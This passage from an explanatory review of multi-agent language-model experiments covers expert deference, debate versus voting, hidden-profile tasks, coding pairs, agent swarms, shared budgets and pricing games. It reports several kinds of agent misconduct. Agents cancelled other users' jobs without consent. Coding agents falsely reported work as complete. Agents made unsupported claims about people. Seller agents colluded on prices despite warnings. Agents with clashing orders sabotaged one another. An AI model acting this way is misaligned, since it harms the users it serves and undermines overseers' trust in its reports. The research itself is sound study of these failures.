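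Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon (NASA Moon Survival) or a fire on a yacht (Lost at Sea). The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in an official ranking, and a random order would average about 75. In the third, Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and a random order would average 5. The facts that all four agents share in this task point to the wrong ranking.

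Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning or, in the election task, all the facts that the others lacked. Some teams didn't know which agent was the expert. Others got a prompt naming the expert, with instructions to start from its complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. In the control teams, all four agents had the expert's information. The table shows average errors, so lower is better.

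| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival tasks, so identifying the expert was not the teams' main problem there. It did help in the election task, where teams that weren't told who the expert was had done worse than a random order. Teams of four experts did about as well as a single expert, although this control had only nine runs per task. The mixed teams therefore did worse because three of their members knew less, not because of discussion itself.

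Another version gave each agent a quarter of the expert information and compared the team with a single agent that held all of it. On the moon task, the team's error averaged about twice the single agent's, even when everyone knew who held which facts. On the election task, telling the agents who held which facts cut the team's excess error from 66 to 17 percent, and the remaining excess is too small to distinguish from zero in 30 runs. The failure is therefore less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. All of these agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024.

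### What the 41 percent measures

For the question benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues used stronger models and mixed them within teams. The team for the very hard Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) combined GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team answered 100 questions per benchmark. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their expert member "even when told who the expert is".

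The figures don't support that wording, because they come from the teams that did not know who the expert was. They measure the distance from the at-least-one-correct bound.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
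| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| HLE (text only) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Teams that were told which member was the expert fell 3.7 to 24.2 percent short of the bound, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. That lead is not evidence of teamwork, because the researchers chose the expert separately for each question from the members that had answered it correctly. Naming the expert was therefore close to giving the team the answer, and real teams have no such guide. A team that copied the named agent every time would have reached the bound, so the teams did sometimes fail to defer.

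Teams without such help are the realistic case. On four benchmarks they scored between half a point and two points below the best single model. They did clearly worse only on MATH-500, where the team had the weakest members. Those members scored 73.5, 59.5, 37.5 and 33.5 percent individually, so the best agent had to persuade teammates who were often wrong. The format of the discussion also mattered. When the same four models wrote out answers, read one another's and revised their own, they scored 70 percent.

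Overall, these teams roughly matched their best member and sometimes fell well below it, which is a much milder result than a 41 percent loss. They are still inefficient, because a team needs at least 24 model calls where its best member needs one.

### Deference and compromise

To find out why teams neglected a named expert, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label the turns in about 30 conversations per task. A non-expert could *defer* by adopting the expert's ranking because of the expert's standing, or *compromise* by proposing a middle position. An expert could *persist* or *give way*. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94 percent of the labels.

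In one moon conversation, an agent wanted to move the portable heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the light side of the moon and that their spacesuits control temperature. A third agent said the expert had a point but suggested eighth place as a compromise.

The gap between team and expert tended to be larger when members compromised (correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the election task) and smaller when they deferred to the expert (−0.44 and −0.68). It also tended to be larger when the expert gave way (0.58 and 0.61). In Lost at Sea, none of these relationships was statistically detectable, and the relationship between the expert's persistence and the gap ran in the opposite direction from the other two tasks.

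These correlations are partly built into the measure, because a team that adopts the expert's ranking must score about as well as the expert. They also don't show that compromise caused the loss, because a team whose members start far from the expert will have both more to compromise about and a larger gap to close. The control with four experts is better evidence, since it changed only who knew what.

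Pappu and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this, for example by comparing a chatbot with the same model before that training. Instructions did not fully correct the habit. An automatic search for a better prompt on the moon task ended with one that told agents to copy the expert exactly. With that prompt, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own error of 13.6.

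The gap also grew with team size. In teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks. This is partly because each team had only one expert and answered by vote, so the expert held half the votes in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight. The result suggests that adding agents who know less can widen the gap, but it doesn't show that eight equally informed agents would do worse than four.

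The same tendency may protect a team from a bad member. In another test, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team do worse, and the teams' errors barely rose. But Pappu and colleagues ran only three trials per condition, and a ranking that is wrong in every position is easy to resist. A saboteur that told one plausible lie, or one that was named as the expert, would be a harder test. In the second case, the prompts that improved deference would help the saboteur.

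The researchers contrast their agents with human teams, which, according to earlier studies, match their best member once they know who it is. They did not test human teams themselves, so the comparison relies on experiments with different people and procedures.

### Debate against voting

If discussion dilutes expertise, a team might do better by voting without it. As mentioned earlier, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that a vote over five separate answers beat a debate among five agents by about three points. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven test sets.

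With Qwen, the whole difference between voting and debate came from arithmetic. Voting got 99 percent of the sums right and debate got 76 percent, fewer than the 81 percent a single agent got right. On the other six test sets, voting and debate both averaged about 73 percent. With Llama, voting also led by 2 to 3 points outside arithmetic. Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 percent after five.

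Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what happens when agents read one another's answers. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and every answer it reads adds one to the matching count. Suppose an agent has 6 counts out of 10 on the right answer, and so a belief of 0.6. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of them are right, and its new belief is

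(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

The belief follows a martingale, meaning its expected value stays the same however long the debate lasts. Individual debates can still move far toward the right answer or a wrong one, but these shifts cancel out on average.

Voting improves accuracy when agents' errors are independent, and debate removes that independence. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If a debate has led all five to the same answer, the vote changes nothing and the team is right 60 percent of the time.

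In the model, agents count answers and ignore arguments. Debate is supposed to help because a correct proof should persuade more agents than a wrong one. Even so, the agents' average accuracy in the experiments stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Debate can do better in principle, since Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent when Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer. A version that needs no answer key, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous majority's answer, reached 75.8 percent, below the 76.9 percent from voting without debate.

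The advice to vote does not carry over to teams whose members differ in ability. Pappu and colleagues found that discussion beat a vote on all five benchmarks and doubled the score on HLE from 14 to 28 percent. Choi and colleagues mostly used copies of one model, which have little new information to give one another, whereas in Pappu and colleagues' team GPT-5 scored 29 percent alone on HLE and its teammates 15 percent or less. A vote counts all four models equally, but in a discussion the strongest may persuade the others.

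The kind of question matters too. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring agents to agree improved results by 2.8 percent on knowledge tests, while voting improved them by 13.2 percent on reasoning tests. Qwen showed roughly the same pattern, losing most from debate on arithmetic and gaining slightly on medical questions.

### Hidden profiles

In most of these tests at least one agent could have answered alone, but in hidden-profile tasks, which social psychologists devised in the 1980s, no member can. The facts that every member has are chosen to favor a wrong option. The private facts together show that a different option is right, but no single one is enough, and no member knows which facts are private.

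*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks worst. But one leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, while the driveway to North Hill is still open.

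The benchmark has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. A generated task qualified if GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts solved it at least 80 percent of the time and agents with only their own facts at most 20 percent of the time. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts.

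The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 percent in groups and 98.1 percent when given all the facts. General ability poorly predicted how well the other models did in groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in groups than when given all the facts, and discussion did not help GPT-5 Nano.

#### Where the information gets lost

Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks to distinguish failures to share the facts from failures to combine them.

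| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and one doubt about the favorite, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message lists all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once agents had shared the facts, they almost always drew the right conclusion. They went wrong by agreeing on the popular option before the private facts had come up. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy only from 23.3 to 36.7 percent on three tasks, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either, as accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and had dropped to 13.3 percent by 20.

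Adding an agent told to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on those three tasks from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. Dissent seems to help groups that settle on an answer too early and disrupt groups that already share information well.

The ordinary discussion was a rather weak baseline because its prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which discourages them from listing what they know. The scores also depend heavily on which tasks are used. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent on the full benchmark but 17.3 percent on these 18 tasks, so the gain from a better format may be smaller elsewhere. The effect of group size is also hard to judge. GPT-4.1 groups of three reached 51.4 percent and groups of seven only 2.3 percent, but the larger groups had different tasks, only five for each size, and more facts to gather.

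#### Compared with people

People also find these tasks hard. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups spend more time on facts everyone has than on facts only one member has, and find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

Li and colleagues had 96 people work in groups of four on three of their tasks, with a 15-minute chat and small payments for right answers. People chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before talking, 38.5 percent afterward and 60.4 percent when they had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 percent. Discussion closed about half of the gap between initial and full-information accuracy for people and about a third for the model. The agents were better than people at reasoning from complete information but worse at pooling scattered information.

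#### A newer model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test on more recent models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four Claude agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted between two options. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

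The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because the facts they held in common misled them and discussion didn't correct the error. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but the published figures look more like a jump by one model than a steady climb. The figures don't show what Mythos 5 groups did differently, such as whether they shared more facts or gave more weight to a lone dissenter.

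An agent that readily believes others will pool information well but is also easy to deceive. Anthropic tested vulnerability to deception separately by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not warned that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice contradictions between reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

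Anthropic argues that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. The same model did best on both tests, and the more likely explanation is that better models are more selective about what they believe, which would reduce both failures.

### Training agents to share

All the models discussed so far learned mainly from single-agent tasks. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, instead trained agents as a team on a very simple pooling task. Each of four agents holds a private number from 1 to 99, written in words, and at least one of them must submit the complete list in order. The agents run on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They have no roles or turns and can send messages whenever they like.

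After each attempt, all four agents receive the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

Here S is 1 if any agent submitted the right list and 0 otherwise. Any success therefore scores higher than any failure, and a quick success scores higher than a long one. The program makes eight attempts at each problem and reinforces what the agents did in the better ones, without assigning credit to individual agents.

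Teams trained this way solved 93 percent of new problems. Jha and colleagues gave two other groups the same amount of practice. Agents that learned by imitating successful teams solved 35 percent, and agents that earned a reward only for their own correct list solved 13 percent.

The last figure shows how much incentives matter. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so an agent rewarded individually gains nothing by sending it. During training, more and more of these agents read their messages before sending anything, and many ended up never sending. With the shared reward, early in training about half the teams had a member that never sent its number, but by the end about 80 percent had settled on a single broadcast from each agent.

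The prompt explained the task and included an example broadcast, so the agents didn't have to work out that sharing was worthwhile. During training, they developed their own convention of sending their number once and early to meet a goal the designers set through the reward.

Jha and colleagues also tested the agents in teams larger than those they had trained in. The advantage over the other methods lasted up to 12 agents, but all the methods struggled at 16. Larger teams are harder because an agent needs every teammate's number. If it receives each number correctly with independent probability q, then in a team of N it gets all of them with probability q^(N−1). If q is 0.95, that probability is 86 percent for a team of four and 46 percent for a team of 16.

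In a second task, agents searched separate copies of a maze for its exit and could tell one another which branches they had tried. Rewarding each agent individually worked about as well as the shared reward here, because a teammate's report helps the agent that reads it earn its own reward. Teams of six trained on the shared reward beat six agents trained and run separately by about seven points. The whole study used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact figures could change if it were repeated.

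The number task is cheap enough for outsiders to try. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from the company that hosts many open models, estimates that it takes about $50 and five hours on two graphics processors. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news summary, the team trained for 75 updates, and its success rate rose from 6.6 percent in the first five to 82.3 percent in the last five. The tokens used per attempt fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The trained model solved 26 of 32 problems it had not seen before. An untrained team that was given eight attempts at each problem, with only the best one kept, reached only 37.5 percent and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. A second run, with Hugging Face's training software, reached 60.9 percent on new problems after 50 updates.

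### Fixed or trainable?

The evidence is against a fixed limit on how well agents pool knowledge. Mythos 5 groups did far better than groups of other Claude models, a simple format change raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80 percent, and even a tiny model learned to share reliably when it was rewarded for the whole team's success.

The number task is much easier than a hidden profile, however, because every agent knows that the others need its number. In a hidden profile, agents don't know that they hold anything special, and recognizing this is the hard part. Training agents to state everything they know at the start could get around this problem, since stating everything nearly solved Li and colleagues' tasks. But each of their agents had only a handful of facts. An agent that has read thousands of pages would have to choose what to pass on without knowing what its teammates lack.

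Deference may be harder to train than information sharing. The instruction to copy the expert improved teams on the moon task, but an agent that always copies whoever seems most knowledgeable will also copy that agent's mistakes. A shared reward could teach agents when to defer, because teams that sided with the right member would earn more. Jha and colleagues' tasks don't test this, because no agent in them has to choose between conflicting opinions. Researchers could test it by training teams on hidden profiles with a shared reward, then giving them new profiles in which the private fact is sometimes false.

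## Experiments with shared code, shared resources and clashing instructions

An agent in a discussion can ignore its teammates and still give the right answer. But when agents edit the same program, spend the same budget or have opposite instructions for the same computer, one agent's actions can undo another's work. Several experiments published in 2026 cover these situations.

### Two agents, one program

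Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (*CooperBench*, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, both agents start from the same version of a library's code, and each has to add a different feature. For example, both agents change the code that saves images, one to make the images editable and the other to add backups.

The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes. Each reads only its own assignment, but they can message each other at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. If the agents have rewritten the same lines in different ways, a merge conflict results. A small language model cleans up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, and the pair fails if any others remain. Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so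 every task can be solved. But in 77.3 percent of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict.

The comparison is with one agent that adds both features itself.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
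| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |
| All five | 1,039 | 558 | 46% |

The paper's summary gives an average drop of 30 percent, but the drop calculated from these counts is larger. Khatua and colleagues changed the figure to "at least 30%" in the version for the October 2026 COLM conference. All five models are at least a year old.

The pair had more computing available, since each agent could take up to 100 actions, but the lone agent knew both assignments and could see all the code. The benchmark also gives no credit for finishing sooner, which is a common reason for splitting up programming work. Even so, a pair of good programmers should manage features this small, which change 52 lines on average. The conference version reports that human pairs solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Weak programming doesn't explain the result, because pairs of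 the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone.

#### What went wrong

Pairs of agents that could message each other spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so, but did about as well as pairs that could not. Communication reduced merge conflicts, especially when an agent stated its plan at the start. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the rest. But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write incompatible code. In one case, two agents successfully divided the lines but never discussed which values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

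*Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a 2026 study of the same problem, uses hidden tests to find features that break after a clean merge. In one condition, agents see the changes others have completed, which helps to separate failures caused by outdated information from other failures.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42 percent, an agent clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it had not. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other 26 percent were communication failures, such as vague or late messages and unanswered questions. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, got no reply, and both agents went ahead on assumptions that might not have matched.

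*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (Stanford HAI, 2026) includes an example of the most common failure. One agent warned its partner that adding both agents' sections to its own copy "WILL create a merge conflict". The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the other agent's part, and did so.

Khatua and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that training plays a role. Chatbots learn to distrust claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them, but an agent working on a separate copy has to trust what its partner says about code it can't see. The researchers also identified the causes of failure by reading a small sample, and a single failed run can contain both a broken promise and an unanswered question.

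A few pairs coordinated well. In some, both agents confirmed who would do which part. Some divided files or ranges of lines. In others, one agent set out complete alternatives and its partner chose one. Khatua and colleagues describe all of this as unprompted, but their standard prompt told agents to split a shared file into sections "with specific line ranges", so the pairs that divided lines were following an instruction. Reassigning the work is a better example of spontaneous division of labor, because the prompt gave each agent its own feature and did not suggest trading. It still served the designers' aim of getting both features working.

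On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. If agents succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6 percent for two would imply about 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, so adding agents seems to have made each one less likely to succeed.

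### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic's August 2026 report on multi-agent systems, which also contains the hidden-profile test described earlier, extends the problem to swarms of 10 to 80 agents. Anthropic told each swarm to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own computer, and each swarm had a forum and a shared repository. The swarms ran for 12 hours.

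To add its work to the main version of a program, an agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm merged. It also measured code sharing, the percentage of code that others wrote in the files an agent works on. If an agent wrote 20 lines of a 100-line file, its code sharing for that file is 80 percent.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
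|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but they merged few. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts because most agents kept to files they had written almost entirely themselves. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited one another's files and still merged most of their work.

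CooperBench showed that a high merge rate doesn't mean the parts work together, and the finished games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a speed that didn't suit people. Anthropic did not compare the swarms with a single agent working for 12 hours, so the experiment can't show whether 80 agents built a better game than one would have. It is better evidence of how the models divide work. Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflict, but it limits a group to work that separates cleanly.

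Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. The basic one told agents to form teams. Another specified teams such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference to the result, although an appointed leader helped a great deal in some of the experiments on shared budgets described below.

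### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, the separate line of work in which a programmer prepares changes, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

An agent's choice depends on its model, the code that runs it and what it has read. If all three are the same, 30 agents are like 30 attempts by one agent, so a name that the model picks 60 percent of the time will come up about 18 times. People rarely match as often, because they draw on different lives and habits. Anthropic found the same pattern in other tasks. Agents in a writing workshop, with no guidance on subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can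 translate its own code, although they could have talked to one another and chosen differently.

In the terms used here, this is a property of an aggregate. An experimenter could find the favorite branch name by asking one agent 30 times. But the name causes trouble only when a group of agents uses it in one repository.

Shared habits also make rare mistakes more dangerous. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 percent chance of making the same bad decision. If they decide independently, the chance that at least half of them make it is about 1 in 28 million. If they all decide alike, the chance is 1 in 10. Real copies fall between these extremes, and agents that have read different things will differ more than agents in a laboratory.

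Anthropic also attributes to the agents' similarity the excessive requests they made when managing jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked for a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Their similarity probably made the requests build up faster, but it isn't the only explanation. Any agent gains by asking more often than its rivals, so a group of quite different agents might have done the same. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

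### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

The agents in the game swarms had a common task. In *Worse Together*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship program, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people who need the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents in some teams could exchange messages, while those in "silent teams" could not. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments, with up to five models in each. The models are Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

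#### A shared budget

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers have jobs that must run overnight on a shared token budget. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a product launch decision. Viktor's ten are for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 are routine checks, and Rosa's two-stage job can wait until Friday.

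All the jobs start automatically, and each needs most of the night. If no agent intervenes, they run side by side, the budget runs out about a third of the way through, and none finishes. A good plan would cancel Omar's and Rosa's jobs immediately, run all of Nadia's for 72 million tokens and spend most of the remaining budget on Viktor's first five. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible value. Agents don't see the values, but they can infer the priorities from what the researchers tell them.

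With Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 percent of the best possible value, the team with messages 30 percent and the silent team 7 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams' lower scores coincided with low participation, late starts and spending on jobs that never finished.

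By contrast, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The agents had to cut some jobs, and cutting other users' jobs without asking was often better for the total than letting the budget run out to avoid interfering, though the users whose jobs were cut would probably not consider that a success.

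Adding a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. The leader helped even when it could only advise. With instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a leader beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. This comparison is uneven because Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to put the budget "where it does the most good per token" but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

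In a related environment, four agents tried to get their users' repairs into a program before a release deadline, with too few machines to test every repair. Teams of Opus 5 agents merged repairs worth 81 percent of the best possible value, and Sonnet 5 teams 78 percent, while the coordinator reached 92 percent with Opus 5 and 93 percent with Sonnet 5. Teams rarely merged the most valuable repairs first. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader announced at the start which repair would be left out, teams of both models reached 97 percent. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order alone.

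These two environments suggest why a leader might help with a budget but not with a game. Sharing a budget depends mainly on deciding what to cut, which a leader can do. Building a game takes thousands of decisions that have to fit together, and a CEO that hands out assignments makes only a few of them.

#### A full clinic

In the third environment, urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full. To see one of them in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient, and a run counts as a success for the urgent patient only if the agent does both. In some scenarios each caller gives all the facts at once, and in others the facts arrive over two to five calls. The table shows the success rates.

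| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The team trailed in every row, but for three of the models the gap was small until the facts were scattered, which resembles the failures on hidden profiles. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, though, some agent had all the facts by the end 80 percent of the time, so pooling them was usually not the problem. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer something other than an appointment, such as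 a waitlist or the emergency department.

Messaging did not help much either. Silent teams, which could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, did at least as well as teams that could send messages for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for teams with messaging.

Three instructions solved most of the problem. They told agents never to substitute anything for a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5. Both final rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator worked without those instructions and might also have improved with them.

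#### A group order

The last environment involves group meals, restaurant reservations and trips for 4 to 16 people. One person makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying a larger share of the bill so that the trip is cheaper for everyone else. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did.

Much of the failure here came from the delay between sending a message and reading it. In at least 94 percent of the runs that ended in an order, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47 to 67 percent of them, depending on the model. The order honored the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the agent had read it, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it had not. Agents also often overrode what another agent had put in the order, and in more than half of the Claude runs they made claims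 about people that were unsupported by anything they had read.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude runs with different fixes. With Opus 5, agents honored the request in 45.5 percent of plain reruns and in 47.4 percent when only a leader could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the rate to 73.1 percent. With Sonnet 5, the block raised it from 30.3 to 62.3 percent. A leader had solved the shared-budget problem but made little difference here, because the agent placing the order already had the authority to do so but hadn't read a message that was waiting for it.

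#### Why the coordinator did better

The coordinator did better than the team with less computing. Running all 74 scenarios of the public benchmark once takes about 3.4 billion tokens with an Opus 5 team that can send messages. Running every arrangement takes about 5.4 billion, which leaves about 2 billion for the coordinator and any other arrangements combined.

But the coordinator had everyone's requests in a single memory and was also instructed to serve everyone. Each agent in a team had instructions from one user, and none had the group's total as its goal. Some of the gap is therefore the familiar result of agents serving different users, which would also appear among people with separate assistants. A team whose agents all had the coordinator's instructions would show how much of the gap comes from splitting the work. The release experiment partly tests this, since the teams caught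 up once every agent knew the common priorities.

Language models wrote the scenarios, and a Claude model judged whether an agent had consented to losing a job and whether a claim had support. Nobody checked those judgments against human ones. A program computed the main scores from the record of each run, so they don't depend on the model's judgments.

### Sellers that stop competing

When agents have rival aims, a group can benefit its members at others' expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, where they sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximize its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, and competition pushes the price down toward cost.

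The agents avoided this. When they had a private channel, one proposed coordinating in the first round, since a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list.

The result isn't unique to Anthropic's agents, which were copies of its own models. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, seller agents also came to keep prices high without a private channel. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop them when collusion was profitable and the market's rules didn't prevent it. In another experiment, agents competed for a cheap, fast computing queue, and pairs of them sometimes helped each other to the front while the others waited.

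Each seller's own profit goal already predicts an agreement on a price floor, because undercutting the others could start a price war that would cost the seller more later. Economists explain collusion among firms in the same way. The floor is still a candidate for a collective goal, since no seller's instructions mention it and each seller gives something up to keep it. A known final round would separate the two explanations, because a seller that pursues only its own profit has no reason to keep the floor once the others can no longer punish it.

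Copies of a model don't always cooperate either. Another of Anthropic's games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

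Anthropic's last experiment gave three copies of one model instructions that could not all be carried out. The copies had four hours to rewrite the same running Python program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with increasing aggression while protecting their own. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, every agent agreed to a truce, or the agents never settled.

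In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful cases, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, apologized in writing, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide.

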